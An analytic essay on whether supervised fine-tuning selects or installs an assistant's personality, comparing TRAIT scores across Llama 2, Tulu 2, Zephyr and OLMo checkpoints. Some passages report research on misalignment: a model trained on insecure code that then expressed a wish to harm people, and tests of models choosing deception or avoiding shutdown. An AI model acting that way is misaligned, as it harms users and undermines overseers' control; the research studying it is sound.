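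Later work has narrowed but not settled the hypothesis, which *OpenScholar*'s expert calls an open question. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) points out that results from few examples or from prompting show only that superficial methods work to some degree, not how much of alignment is superficial. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) accepts that much of the difference between base and chat models lies in a small set of stylistic tokens, but argues that reasoning ability may be less superficial. The hypothesis is therefore better supported for manner than for skill, and personality scores are closer to manner.

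### The persona selection model

"Style" is too narrow a word for a profile that includes considerate advice and low scores on psychopathy. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give a fuller version of the selection account in *The Persona Selection Model*. They are researchers at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and they credit the idea to earlier writers. To predict text well, a base model has to learn how different people and fictional characters talk and what they want. Marks and colleagues call these characters personas. Training on dialogues then refines one of them, the Assistant, and chatbot users mainly interact with that character.

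In its formal statement, the persona selection model treats training as an update on evidence. The base model starts with a probability distribution over what the Assistant might be like, and each demonstration raises the probability of characters who would have given that reply. By Bayes' rule:

*P*(persona | prompt, reply) ∝ *P*(reply | prompt, persona) × *P*(persona)

A few demonstrations could shift a base model strongly toward one character. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 10 per cent to a courteous character and 90 per cent to a curt one, and the courteous character is ten times as likely to give each demonstrated reply. The odds in favour of the courteous character start at 1 to 9, then rise to 10 to 9 after one demonstration and 100 to 9 after two. After three, its probability is 99 per cent.

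Real fine-tuning is less tidy than this, because one example changes the weights only slightly. Marks and colleagues themselves think it goes somewhat beyond the evidence to say that fine-tuning simply is this kind of updating. But this account does explain why training a model to talk patiently would also affect the advice it gives, which the loss alone doesn't explain. Someone who answers strangers patiently is also more likely to recommend the considerate option, and pretraining text contains that correlation. The account also predicts that traits change together. Few developers were probably aiming for assistants' lower openness and extraversion, but both would fit a careful, professional character.

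The main evidence is that narrow training has wide effects. Models trained to write insecure code that users hadn't asked for later expressed a wish to harm people. A model trained to use archaic names for birds answered other questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century, saying, for example, that the United States has 38 states. Both results go beyond the content of the examples, but they make sense if the model infers what sort of person would write them. Evidence also comes from inside the models. Marks and colleagues cite work that found a direction separating the Assistant from other characters in chat models, and found the same direction in their base models, where it corresponds to helpful human types. Persona vectors, which form early in pretraining, also support this explanation.

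In the LessWrong comments on *the persona selection model*, one reader objected that the theory would also have seemed right if the model trained on insecure code had stayed harmless, since most people who write such code are merely untrained. Someone replied that the training examples insert security holes for no apparent reason, which well-meaning beginners don't do. The reader didn't accept this but admitted that the result with bird names was harder to explain away. The objection partly applies to personality scores too. A theory deserves less credit for explaining a profile after the fact than for predicting it, and the point above about openness and extraversion only explains the scores afterward.

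Agreeableness is also a poor trait for testing the theory. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short summary of the post, acknowledges that the company trains Claude to respond warmly. When the demonstrations are warm, both accounts predict a warm model. Behaviour that no demonstration shows is better evidence. Marks and colleagues mention that Claude expresses distress at repeated harmful requests, though they don't know of any training that would directly encourage this.

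### Changing what pretraining supplies

If SFT selects from what pretraining supplies, then changing the pretraining data should change the finished assistant, even if the demonstrations stay the same. Two teams have tested this by training models from scratch.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. They trained one on ordinary web text, one on web text with most discussion of AI filtered out, and two on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1 per cent of the total, that described AI systems behaving either badly or well in high-stakes situations. Late in base training, they also included a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions, which makes their base models better suited than most to TRAIT, which uses the same format.

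The four base models had nearly the same Big Five scores but differed on the Dark Triad. The model trained on documents about well-behaved AI scored lower on Machiavellianism and psychopathy than both the ordinary model and the one trained on documents about badly behaved AI. The filtered model scored closer to chance, probably because it had learned little about what an AI system would do.

All four models then went through the same SFT and DPO, with data from OLMo 3. Dark Triad scores generally fell, and most of the differences between the models disappeared, so for these traits the shared later training mattered more than the pretraining data. Psychopathy scores may have stayed higher in two of the models, but Tice and colleagues call that result inconclusive. They published trait scores only for the base models and the models after DPO, so the convergence could have happened during either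 SFT or DPO.

Both installation and selection can explain why the models converged. The four datasets differed only in what they said about AI. All of them contained huge amounts of writing by patient, considerate people, so SFT could select the same character in every model.

The differences remained on another test, in which Tice and colleagues asked the models to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in scenarios about topics such as deception and avoiding shutdown. The table gives the share of misaligned choices. For the last column, they told the model in the prompt that it was a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

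| Pretraining data | Base model | After SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 34% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 28% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 21% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 9% |

The demonstrations and preference pairs covered everyday safety, such as toxic or dangerous requests, and hardly touched on these scenarios. Later training mostly replaced the model's earlier inclinations in areas it covered heavily, such as ordinary manners, but left them in place where it covered little. The model trained on text about badly behaved AI complicates this account, since it ended up behaving better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier for later training to target.

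Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, deliberately put a character into the pretraining data. They wrote a constitution, a list of values for an assistant, and had a chat model write first-person reflections based on it. They inserted these into about a tenth of the pretraining documents, each after a special marker for the assistant. The reflections averaged 53 tokens and added only 0.55 per cent to the data. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and models with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. They included the reflections from the start for some models, only in the last phase of pretraining for others, and not at all for the rest.

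All the models then had the same SFT on 300,000 single-turn conversations and no preference training afterwards, so any effect of this later stage must come from demonstrations. The chat model that wrote the replies, however, had presumably had preference training. The team tested the models on moral dilemmas unlike anything in the training data and counted how often they chose the risky option. At the larger scale, models trained on the persona from the start did 18 percentage points better than ordinary models and 19 points better than models trained on it only late. At the smaller scale, the advantages were only about 2 and 4 points.

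Minder and colleagues also compared two sets of demonstrations with the same prompts. One kept the original replies, and the other had replies rewritten to express the persona. The improvement on the dilemmas appeared only with the rewritten replies. Using the same assistant marker in SFT as in pretraining made little difference. The persona was in the base model in both cases, but it appeared only when the demonstrations expressed it. This is close to a direct observation of selection, at least for a character that researchers had planted.

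They then removed from SFT every example that cited a particular article of the constitution. Models with the early persona still cited that article 21 per cent as often as they did after the full SFT, while ordinary models never cited it. The remaining citations must have come from pretraining, but the 79 per cent drop suggests that most citations depended on the removed examples. Ordinary models could also cite articles that appeared only in their SFT data, so demonstrations can create at least some habits that pretraining did not.

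Minder and colleagues conclude that later training decides which persona the assistant becomes but cannot install values that pretraining did not supply. Their evidence does not establish the second claim, because they tried only one kind of SFT on small models, and a longer or different one might have done more. They also tested values in dilemmas, not the Big Five. It is also unsettled when in pretraining the values must be supplied. Tice and colleagues found that a billion tokens of extra training at the very end of pretraining, half of them synthetic, worked almost as well as documents spread throughout. After SFT and DPO, the models made 15 and 13 per cent misaligned choices respectively when the prompt gave them no role. The documents described situations close to the test questions, which may be why late training was enough.

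### Telling selection from installation

A little algebra shows why trait scores can't separate selection from installation. Suppose the model's replies are a mixture of characters:

*p*(reply | prompt) = *w*₁*p*₁(reply | prompt) + *w*₂*p*₂(reply | prompt) + …

Each *p*ₖ describes how one character replies, and *w*ₖ is how likely the model is to write as that character. Selection changes only the weights *w*, while installation changes a character or adds a new one. The SFT loss and the TRAIT score both depend only on the left-hand side, so the same rise in score from 60 to 85 can occur because an agreeable character's share grows from 10 to 90 per cent or because a neutral character becomes agreeable.

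A researcher could fine-tune copies of one base model on 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 demonstrations and test each copy with TRAIT. If SFT selects a character, most of the rise in agreeableness should come early and then level off, whereas if SFT builds one, the score should keep rising as the examples cover more kinds of situation. An early rise wouldn't be conclusive, though, because a model can easily learn a tone that every example shares, even without an existing character to draw on. The test would be stronger if the demonstrations left out the trait. If a hundred helpful but dry answers about chemistry and spreadsheets still raised agreeableness, the model would have to be drawing on what it already associates with helpful people.

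The other test prompts the base model without changing its weights. Marks and colleagues describe an early method of making an assistant by showing a base model fourteen conversations in which an assistant behaves helpfully, and then adding the user's question. If a base model with such a prompt scored as high on agreeableness as its SFT checkpoint, SFT would not have needed to add anything to produce the score. The model might simply copy the tone of polite examples, like those in URIAL, so the researcher should also try curt ones. If the score is high after polite examples and low after curt ones, the base model can play both characters and is not particularly biased toward the agreeable one. If the score stays high even after curt but competent examples, pretraining itself ties helpfulness to kindness.

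A low score would be harder to interpret, because a small base model may fail to follow the examples for reasons unrelated to character. Tice and colleagues took a step towards this test by telling their base models they were AI systems before giving them TRAIT, but showed them no sample conversations. Lee and colleagues used none either, so Llama 2 7B's near-chance agreeableness score might rise a good deal after a few example conversations.

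Whether SFT selects a character or installs one would matter to a developer who wants a different personality profile. If SFT selects, a few hundred well-chosen demonstrations might be enough, but they would also bring in the other traits that pretraining associates with that character. For instance, demonstrations of a blunter assistant might also make the model less conscientious. If SFT installs, the developer could change bluntness with less risk to other traits, but would need demonstrations covering many more situations.

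## Personality scores at successive checkpoints of Llama 2, Tulu 2, Zephyr and OLMo

The effect of SFT should show up as a difference in trait scores between the base model and the SFT checkpoint, whether SFT selects a character or builds one. Lee and colleagues published TRAIT scores for 19 models, including two complete series of base, SFT and DPO checkpoints, one starting from Llama 2 7B and the other from Mistral 7B. They concluded from the Llama 2 series that SFT does most to shape a model's personality and that DPO has only a marginal effect. The Mistral series, in their appendix, does not fit that conclusion.

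The table gives the mean score over three prompt wordings. Random answers would score about 50.

| Checkpoint | Agreeableness | Neuroticism | Extraversion | Openness | Psychopathy | Machiavellianism | Narcissism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (base) | 53.2 | 33.9 | 55.1 | 69.2 | 48.1 | 42.7 | 42.1 |
| Tulu 2 7B (SFT) | 76.0 | 20.2 | 35.3 | 63.2 | 12.7 | 14.9 | 9.8 |
| Tulu 2 7B (DPO) | 75.4 | 22.0 | 35.0 | 61.9 | 9.9 | 13.7 | 8.6 |
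| Llama 2 7B Chat (RLHF) | 76.2 | 38.9 | 47.2 | 60.4 | 21.4 | 29.9 | 19.4 |
| Mistral 7B (base) | 73.8 | 18.2 | 41.3 | 70.6 | 11.9 | 23.4 | 18.6 |
| Mistral 7B SFT alpha | 73.7 | 23.1 | 35.3 | 64.6 | 1.8 | 15.0 | 12.9 |
| Zephyr 7B alpha (DPO) | 67.2 | 40.0 | 35.2 | 56.2 | 8.5 | 18.0 | 13.4 |
| OLMo 7B (base) | 55.7 | 40.2 | 56.1 | 56.7 | 60.1 | 49.7 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 7B Instruct | 66.7 | 33.2 | 44.5 | 62.1 | 39.2 | 24.5 | 23.4 |

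Conscientiousness, which the table leaves out, rose after fine-tuning in all three model series. It went from 75.6 in Llama 2 to 85.8 in the Tulu 2 SFT checkpoint, and from 60.2 in base OLMo to 87.3 in OLMo Instruct. In the Mistral series, SFT raised it from 85.5 to 92.6 under the first prompt wording and from 89.0 to 92.6 under the second. DPO changed the mean by little more than a point in either the Llama 2 or the Mistral series.

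### From Llama 2 to Tulu 2

Agreeableness rose by 22.8 points when Ai2 fine-tuned Llama 2 7B into Tulu 2, then fell by 0.6 during DPO. The net gain is 22.2 points, so SFT accounts for 103 per cent of it and DPO for minus 3 per cent. The same calculation for neuroticism and the Dark Triad gives these results:

| Trait | Change at SFT | Change at DPO | SFT's share of the net change |
|---|---|---|---|
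| Agreeableness | +22.8 | −0.6 | 103% |
| Neuroticism | −13.7 | +1.8 | 115% |
| Psychopathy | −35.4 | −2.8 | 93% |
| Machiavellianism | −27.8 | −1.2 | 96% |
| Narcissism | −32.3 | −1.2 | 96% |

An SFT share above 100 per cent means DPO moved the trait back towards the base model's score. The average of the three Dark Triad scores fell from 44.3 in the base model to 12.5 after SFT and 10.7 after DPO, so SFT accounts for 95 per cent of the change.

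Part of this imbalance could come from the order of the stages, since SFT had already lowered narcissism to 9.8, leaving little for DPO to reduce. But agreeableness still had plenty of room to rise, as Claude 3 Opus scored 86.7 on the same test, and DPO did not change it.

Agreeableness rose at SFT whichever prompt wording was used, by 22.9, 20.1 and 25.3 points, and each Dark Triad trait fell by at least 21 points under all three. The fall in neuroticism depended much more on the wording. It was 16.5 points under the first wording and 24.0 under the third, but only 0.6 under the second, where the base model already scored 19.9. Llama 2 can apparently give calm answers with some prompts before any assistant training. For this trait, SFT may mainly have made the model's answers less dependent on the wording.

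Guessing is unlikely to explain base Llama 2's low agreeableness score of 53.2. If the model already had Tulu 2's inclination, its scores would mean that it answered only 12 per cent of the agreeableness questions based on their content and guessed on the rest, compared with 72 per cent answered based on content for conscientiousness. The agreeableness questions may be harder for a small model to follow, but probably not that much harder, so the rise in agreeableness at SFT looks like a real change.

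During DPO, no trait's mean moved by as much as 3 points, and a single score from 1,000 questions can vary by about that much by chance. But three traits moved in the same direction under every wording. Neuroticism rose slightly, while openness and psychopathy fell. The changes in neuroticism and openness are worth noting because they reappear in Zephyr at several times the size.

### The changes printed in the paper

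The main text of the TRAIT paper gives different figures for the same checkpoints because all the changes it lists come from the first of the three prompt wordings. It lists a change of +0.6 in agreeableness during DPO, whereas the means above give −0.6. Under the first wording, agreeableness was 51.8 in the base model, 74.7 after SFT and 75.3 after DPO, so the listed changes are +22.9 and +0.6. DPO raised agreeableness by 0.5 points under the second wording but lowered it by 3.0 under the third, so the average change across all three is −0.6.

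The caption adds to the confusion by defining the change after SFT as Llama 2's score minus Tulu 2's, which would make the rise in agreeableness −22.9. The printed signs are right only if we subtract the earlier score from the later one. The column heading also has a per cent sign, although the figures are differences in points. However, the 81.1 per cent drop in the Dark Triad that Lee and colleagues report is a relative fall, again under the first wording. The means over all three wordings give a relative fall of 72 per cent.

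The conclusion about SFT still holds, because its effects on most traits are large under any wording. For DPO, however, five of the eight changes differ in sign between the two versions, so we can infer very little from the individual signs for Tulu 2's DPO step, except where all three wordings agree.

### From Mistral 7B to Zephyr

Hugging Face made Zephyr from Mistral 7B in the same two steps, with very different results. The base model already scored 73.8 on agreeableness, the SFT checkpoint scored 73.7, and DPO lowered the score to 67.2. Neuroticism rose from 18.2 to 23.1 at SFT and to 40.0 at DPO, so DPO accounts for 78 per cent of the increase. The scores under each wording were:

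| | Base | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness, first wording | 66.1 | 69.5 | 66.3 |
| Agreeableness, second wording | 79.8 | 77.7 | 69.0 |
| Agreeableness, third wording | 75.6 | 73.8 | 66.4 |
| Neuroticism, first wording | 19.3 | 24.7 | 36.6 |
| Neuroticism, second wording | 17.4 | 24.3 | 42.0 |
| Neuroticism, third wording | 17.9 | 20.2 | 41.4 |

DPO raised neuroticism and lowered agreeableness in every row. The third wording deserves less weight because, with it, the SFT checkpoint changed its answer on 71.4 per cent of questions when the options swapped places, more often than a model choosing at random would. Under the first two wordings it did so on 30.9 and 24.9 per cent. With those two alone, DPO still raised neuroticism by about 15 points and lowered agreeableness by 6.

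So in this series the demonstrations did not raise agreeableness, and preference training made the model less agreeable and less calm. Openness fell by 6.0 points at SFT and by another 8.4 at DPO. These results contradict Lee and colleagues' claim, based on Tulu 2, that preference training has only a marginal effect, and there is no obvious reason to treat Zephyr as the exception.

Demonstrations did affect other traits. The Dark Triad average fell from 18.0 to 9.9 at SFT, and extraversion fell by 6 points. DPO then raised the Dark Triad average to 13.3, but much of the increase came from psychopathy under the unreliable third wording, where the score rose from 3.8 to 20.8. Under the other two wordings, psychopathy stayed below 3.

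A higher neuroticism score doesn't necessarily mean that Zephyr sounds anxious in conversation. A model that has learned to acknowledge people's worries and recommend caution might choose more of the options that the test counts as neurotic. This is a guess, and checking it would mean reading the questions that Zephyr and its SFT checkpoint answer differently.

### Two base models, one SFT profile

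The two series look less contradictory if we compare their SFT checkpoints. Across the seven traits in the first table, base Llama 2 and base Mistral differ by 18.6 points on average, but their SFT checkpoints differ by only 3.0. Both SFT checkpoints score 35.3 on extraversion, and their Machiavellianism scores are 14.9 and 15.0. The one large difference left is in psychopathy, 12.7 against 1.8, and it comes mostly from the third wording. After DPO, the average difference grows to 6.1 points.

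SFT thus seems to have brought both models to an agreeableness score of about 75 from very different starting points, with Llama 2 gaining 23 points and Mistral gaining none. A stage's share of the change is therefore a poor measure of its influence, because it depends on the base model as much as on the training.

The two models' close agreement after training on demonstrations favours the demonstration explanation more than the Mistral scores alone would. If the demonstrations had no influence on the profile, the models would have little reason to agree so closely. But two series are very few, and someone could easily have picked out this comparison after seeing the scores. A shared profile would also be less surprising if the two sets of demonstrations came from similar sources.

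### Finished assistants from the same base models

Meta built Llama 2 Chat on the same base model that Ai2 used for Tulu 2. The two assistants have almost equal agreeableness scores, at 76.2 for Llama 2 Chat and, for Tulu 2, 76.0 after SFT and 75.4 after DPO. Llama 2 Chat scores much higher on neuroticism, at 38.9, compared with 20.2 for Tulu 2 after SFT and 22.0 after DPO. Its neuroticism score is also higher than the Tulu 2 SFT checkpoint's under each wording, by 11 to 26 points.

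Llama 2 Chat's Dark Triad average is 23.6, roughly twice Tulu 2's. This is surprising, because Meta collected over a million comparisons on helpfulness and safety. Without Meta's SFT checkpoint, we can't tell whether SFT or RLHF was responsible. If the model was as low in neuroticism as Tulu 2 after SFT, RLHF must have raised its neuroticism score by nearly 19 points, close to the increase DPO caused in Zephyr. But the difference may already have been there after SFT, if Meta's annotators wrote more cautious replies than the chat models that supplied many of Tulu 2's demonstrations.

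The TRAIT results include five base models with a finished assistant built on each. These pairs show which traits change reliably, but they can't separate the effects of the individual training stages. The arrows run from the base model's mean to the assistant's.

| Pair | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 7B Chat | 53.2 → 76.2 | 33.9 → 38.9 |
| OLMo 7B and OLMo 7B Instruct | 55.7 → 66.7 | 40.2 → 33.2 |
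| Gemma 2B and Gemma 2B Instruct | 58.5 → 70.5 | 29.2 → 32.3 |
| Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 8B Instruct | 71.5 → 76.6 | 21.7 → 35.8 |
| Mistral 7B and Mistral 7B Instruct | 73.8 → 72.4 | 18.2 → 35.6 |

Agreeableness rose by 11 to 23 points in the three models that started below 60 and changed little in the two that started above 70. All five assistants ended between 66.7 and 76.6. We would expect this pattern if assistant training moves models towards a common level, although random answering by the weaker base models could also produce some of it.

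Neuroticism rose in four of the five pairs, and for Llama 3 and Mistral 7B it rose under every wording. The assistants can still fairly be called calm, since they score well below 50. By contrast, on the questionnaires that Han and colleagues used, chat models scored as less neurotic than base models. Both studies include versions of Llama 3 and Mistral 7B. A model may well learn to describe itself as calm while coming to prefer more neurotic advice. On TRAIT at least, low neuroticism is the part of the agreeable profile that assistant training does not reliably produce.

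OLMo is the only pair in the table whose neuroticism fell, but this result depends heavily on the wording. The score dropped by 21.2 points under the first wording, rose by 2.0 under the second and dropped by 1.7 under the third. Agreeableness rose under all three, by 19.1, 11.4 and 2.6 points. For psychopathy, even the direction of change differs between wordings. OLMo Instruct's psychopathy scores have a standard deviation of 24.6 across the three wordings, the largest for any of the 19 models when the prompt did not assign a personality.

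The other two dark traits are more consistent. Machiavellianism fell by 34.0, 26.4 and 15.1 points, and narcissism by 42.4, 29.5 and 21.9. But the gain in agreeableness depends too much on the prompt to count as a second case like Llama 2. We also can't divide the gain between the training stages, because Lee and colleagues report refusals and sensitivity to option order for a model they label as OLMo's SFT version, but no trait scores.

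### Whether the training data predict the scores

Lee and colleagues also tried to explain Tulu 2's scores from the text it was trained on. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B on TRAIT's questions and answers to make a classifier, T-Evaluator, which assigns a text to one of the eight traits and labels it high or low in that trait. They ran the classifier on Tulu2Mix, the demonstrations behind Tulu 2, and on UltraFeedback, the preference data for its DPO step.

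For the demonstrations, they calculated the percentage of items labelled high in a trait minus the percentage labelled low. For example, if 3.0 per cent were labelled high in agreeableness and 2.2 per cent low, the balance would be 0.8. For the preference data, they calculated this balance separately for the chosen and rejected replies, then subtracted the rejected balance from the chosen one. The table shows these balances with the changes in score, which here come from the first wording only, as in the paper.

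| Trait | Change at SFT | Balance in Tulu2Mix | Change at DPO | Chosen minus rejected in UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | +22.9 | 0.80 | +0.6 | −0.0043 |
| Conscientiousness | +10.4 | 2.70 | −0.8 | −0.0019 |
| Extraversion | −22.9 | −1.56 | +1.6 | 0.0002 |
| Neuroticism | −16.5 | −0.17 | +2.7 | −0.0015 |
| Openness | −8.2 | −31.07 | −0.1 | 0.0025 |
| Psychopathy | −49.8 | −0.26 | −1.4 | 0.0026 |
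| Machiavellianism | −35.4 | −0.01 | +0.6 | −0.0009 |
| Narcissism | −37.7 | 0.09 | +0.2 | −0.0007 |

For every trait except narcissism, the balance in the demonstrations has the same sign as the change at SFT. The balances in UltraFeedback are all near zero, as are most of the changes at DPO. Lee and colleagues conclude that the composition of the training data is critical for a model's personality. In the appendix, they report a correlation of 0.79 between data balances and score gaps averaged over several base and tuned models.

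That correlation excludes openness as an outlier. Including it lowers the figure to about 0.19. There is good reason to include it, because openness is by far the most lopsided trait in the demonstrations and should have changed the most if the balance drives the score. It changed the least of the eight traits at SFT. Even without openness, a correlation from seven points is very imprecise. A standard 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.97, and this assumes that the traits are independent, which they aren't. Tulu 2's own figures in the table correlate at 0.60 without openness and −0.08 with it.

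The imbalance in the data doesn't match the size of the score change well either. Tulu2Mix has 326,154 demonstrations, so the balance for Machiavellianism is about 40 more low items than high ones. It is hard to believe that 40 examples lowered the score by 35 points. The persona selection model would offer a more plausible explanation, in which thousands of patient and helpful replies suggest a character who also doesn't manipulate people. Counting only the items that display a trait directly would miss this influence.

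The classifier is another source of doubt. On a 300-item personality questionnaire it had not seen in training, T-Evaluator picked the right trait for 64 per cent of statements, where guessing would give 20 per cent, and the right level for 93 per cent. Those statements are short descriptions of a person, but many demonstrations are not, and the classifier has to assign a trait even to code or a factual answer. This might be why it labels at least 31 per cent of the demonstrations, some 100,000 of them, as low in openness. The classifier also learned traits from TRAIT, so any quirks in that test's options would affect both sides of the comparison.

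A more basic problem is that the balance leaves out the base model. SFT moves a model towards the demonstrations, so its effect should depend on how they differ from what the model already does. Suppose a base model gives considerate advice 30 per cent of the time and inconsiderate advice the other 70. Demonstrations that are 45 per cent considerate and 55 per cent inconsiderate have a balance of −10, but training on them should make the model more considerate. The same training would make a model less considerate if it started at 60 per cent.

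For preference data, the comparison between chosen and rejected replies at least resembles what DPO learns from, but the UltraFeedback figures are suspiciously small. If they are percentages, the largest is a difference of about four replies in 100,000. We would expect a noisy classifier to produce a larger difference than that even if the replies didn't differ. The column may contain fractions instead, in which case the largest difference would be 0.43 percentage points, about half the size of the agreeableness balance in Tulu2Mix.

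Zephyr is the best evidence that these balances are not enough to predict what DPO will do. Hugging Face also used UltraFeedback for Zephyr's preference training, but Zephyr's neuroticism score rose by 16.9 points. If a nearly even balance explains why Tulu 2 barely changed, Zephyr's neuroticism should have stayed flat too or, if anything, fallen, because the figure for that trait is slightly negative.

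A better test would be to fine-tune Llama 2 on two versions of Tulu2Mix, one with the most agreeable replies removed and one with the same number of replies removed at random. If the data's composition matters in the way Lee and colleagues suggest, agreeableness should rise less in the model trained on the first version.

### Tests on newer models

Tulu 3, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 would suit a repeat of the checkpoint comparison, because Ai2 has published their SFT and DPO checkpoints separately. Tice and colleagues made the closest later use of TRAIT, but they give no scores for their models' SFT checkpoints. Their version of OLMo 3's training data had about 2.15 million demonstrations and 260,000 preference pairs, of which 22,303 came from UltraFeedback.

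Tice and colleagues gave the finished models TRAIT with no system prompt, with one calling the model an AI assistant, and with one calling it helpful, honest and harmless. The "helpful, honest and harmless" prompt lowered scores on all three Dark Triad traits, and psychopathy scores were especially sensitive to the choice of prompt. A researcher who tested the base model without a system prompt and the later checkpoints with their usual one could therefore mistake an effect of the prompt for an effect of training.

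*Too Categorical to be Human* compared emotion concepts across OLMo 3's checkpoints using two measures chosen so that a base model would not be penalized merely for failing to answer in a set format. A Big Five study of the same checkpoints would need a similar precaution.

The test would take fairly little compute and no training. TRAIT's 8,000 questions, each in three wordings and two option orders, come to 48,000 short evaluations per checkpoint. If demonstrations give models a common profile, these SFT checkpoints should score close to one another even where their base models don't, at least when their demonstrations are similar. The DPO checkpoints would then show whether Tulu 2 or Zephyr is the more typical case.

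## Who wrote the demonstrations

The SFT checkpoints built on Llama 2 and Mistral had similar trait scores, although their base models' scores were far apart. In both cases, chat models that OpenAI had already given preference training wrote most of the replies in the demonstrations. The similarity is therefore not the good evidence that imitating people produces the agreeable profile that it would be if people had written them. Tulu 2's SFT checkpoint imitates preference-trained models, even though its own preference training comes later.

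### Demonstrations by people

People wrote some of the datasets. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI used contractors' replies to make InstructGPT, a group of assistants built on GPT-3. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (Wang, Ivison and colleagues, 2023) lists the origins of twelve public datasets, two of which people wrote from scratch to train assistants.

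| Dataset | Size | Who wrote the replies | Guidance or selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | about 13,000 prompts | about 40 contractors | Work out what the user wants, skip very unclear tasks, consider truthfulness and harm |
| Llama 2 | 27,540 examples | annotators hired through vendors | Some examples show helpfulness, others safety |
| Dolly | 15,011 examples | employees of Databricks, a software company | Original replies |
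| Open Assistant 1 | 34,795 examples | volunteers | Original replies, which other volunteers rated for quality |

OpenAI found its contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. It gave applicants a screening test and hired those who were sensitive to the preferences of different groups and good at spotting harmful text. It then trained them and answered their questions in a shared chat room. This procedure may well have favoured considerate writers, so their replies could be more agreeable than those of a random group.

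The team that wrote the demonstrations also compared the model's replies for preference training. If these people liked a courteous tone, the model would have learned it both from the replies they wrote and from the replies they chose. Their taste could therefore have shaped the agreeable profile even if it was already present in the SFT checkpoint.

Preference data also affected which SFT checkpoint OpenAI used for InstructGPT. After one pass through the demonstrations, the models began to predict unseen replies less well, but further passes raised both their reward-model scores and people's ratings. OpenAI trained for 16 passes and picked the final SFT model by its reward-model score. Choosing a checkpoint this way has a much weaker influence than reinforcement learning, because all the candidates learned only by imitation.

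Volunteers wrote the Open Assistant replies used to train Tulu 2, but other people's preferences determined which replies were included. The volunteers wrote several possible continuations of each conversation and rated them. Ivison and colleagues then kept only the highest-rated path through each conversation, which left 7,708 examples.

Hired annotators also wrote the replies in No Robots, a smaller dataset from Hugging Face. Zephyr's SFT checkpoint was trained on demonstrations from UltraChat, a set of conversations generated with ChatGPT. The demonstrations for Tulu 3 and OLMo 3 (called Dolci for OLMo 3) combine some human-written data with a larger amount from chat models. These newer families have better records of their training stages than Llama 2, but they don't make it easier to isolate the effect of human demonstrations.

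Hiring people doesn't guarantee human text either, because an annotator can paste the prompt into a chatbot and submit its answer. InstructGPT's contractors are unlikely to have done this, since they wrote their replies before ChatGPT existed. Meta published Llama 2 in July 2023, eight months after ChatGPT's release, so some of Llama 2's annotators could have used ChatGPT. The reply to the user who wanted a brutal roast begins "I'm sorry, but I cannot comply with that request", a very common opening for a chatbot's refusal. This is weak evidence that a chatbot wrote the reply, because an annotator following safety guidelines could easily have written the same sentence.

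Touvron and colleagues found that data from different vendors led to markedly different model performance. But they were checking quality, and an answer pasted from a chatbot might easily pass that check. A better check would record how annotators type, since a long reply that appears all at once was probably copied from elsewhere.

### What went into Tulu 2

Ivison and colleagues list the number of examples from each source in the Tulu 2 mixture. The counts below add up to 330,490, but the final mixture has 326,154 because the team later removed examples that mentioned other language models.

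| Source | Examples | Who or what wrote the replies |
|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | 114,046 | chat models, in conversations that users shared online |
| FLAN | 50,000 | people, mostly as short answers in existing research datasets |
| FLAN, worked reasoning | 50,000 | people, with the reasoning written out |
| WizardLM | 30,000 | OpenAI models |
| Open-Orca | 30,000 | GPT-4 |
| Code-Alpaca | 20,022 | text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model |
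| GPT4-Alpaca | 20,000 | GPT-4 |
| Open Assistant 1 | 7,708 | volunteers |
| Science literature | 7,544 | existing datasets of scientific tasks |
| LIMA | 1,030 | forum users and the LIMA team |
| Questions about the model's identity | 140 | Ivison and colleagues |

Language models wrote the replies in about 65 per cent of these examples. That share understates their influence on the model's manner, because the SFT loss adds up over the tokens of each reply and the models' replies are much longer than the others. In Wang and colleagues' data, a FLAN reply averages 31 tokens, while a ShareGPT conversation averages 3.2 replies of 358 tokens each, or about 1,150 tokens. At those lengths, the ShareGPT examples would contain about 130 million reply tokens and the 50,000 ordinary FLAN examples only 1.6 million. The estimate is rough, since Ivison and colleagues divided the conversations into longer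 blocks than the ones Wang and colleagues measured.

Most of the human-written examples also show little of how an assistant talks to a user. A FLAN answer may be a single label or a short phrase, too short to show warmth or tact. If we count only Open Assistant, LIMA and the identity questions as human conversation, people wrote about 8,900 conversational examples, less than 3 per cent of the mixture. So if the agreeable profile comes from the tone of the demonstrations, most of that tone came from OpenAI's models.

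Ivison and colleagues removed references to systems such as GPT-4 and Claude because they had written their own examples to teach the model its name and developer. A ChatGPT reply that didn't mention ChatGPT stayed in the data, including any sympathetic opening, careful warning or offer of further help. The resulting model could therefore still have ChatGPT's manners, although it would introduce itself as Tulu.

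### Preference training at one remove

Tulu 2's profile could therefore have come from raters. Their choices may have made ChatGPT and GPT-4 more agreeable, and Llama 2 may then have learned to imitate those models' agreeable replies. Because this imitation happens during SFT, the whole effect would appear to come from SFT in a comparison of Tulu 2's checkpoints.

Llama 2 7B gained 22.8 points on agreeableness without any reward or preference training of its own, so imitation is enough to pass the profile on. This result does not establish that demonstrations would have produced the same profile if nobody had trained a model on raters' preferences. A developer who wanted a blunter Tulu 2 would still do well to change its demonstrations first.

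To settle that, we would need to know what Llama 2 7B would score after SFT on human replies to the same prompts. Tulu 2's SFT checkpoint scored 76.0. If the model trained on human replies also scored 76, then having chat models write the replies would have made no difference to agreeableness. If it scored 60, the choice of writer would account for 16 of the 22.8 points. Even then, raters might not be responsible for all 16, because ChatGPT's own demonstrations or base model could have made it more agreeable than the people writing the human replies.

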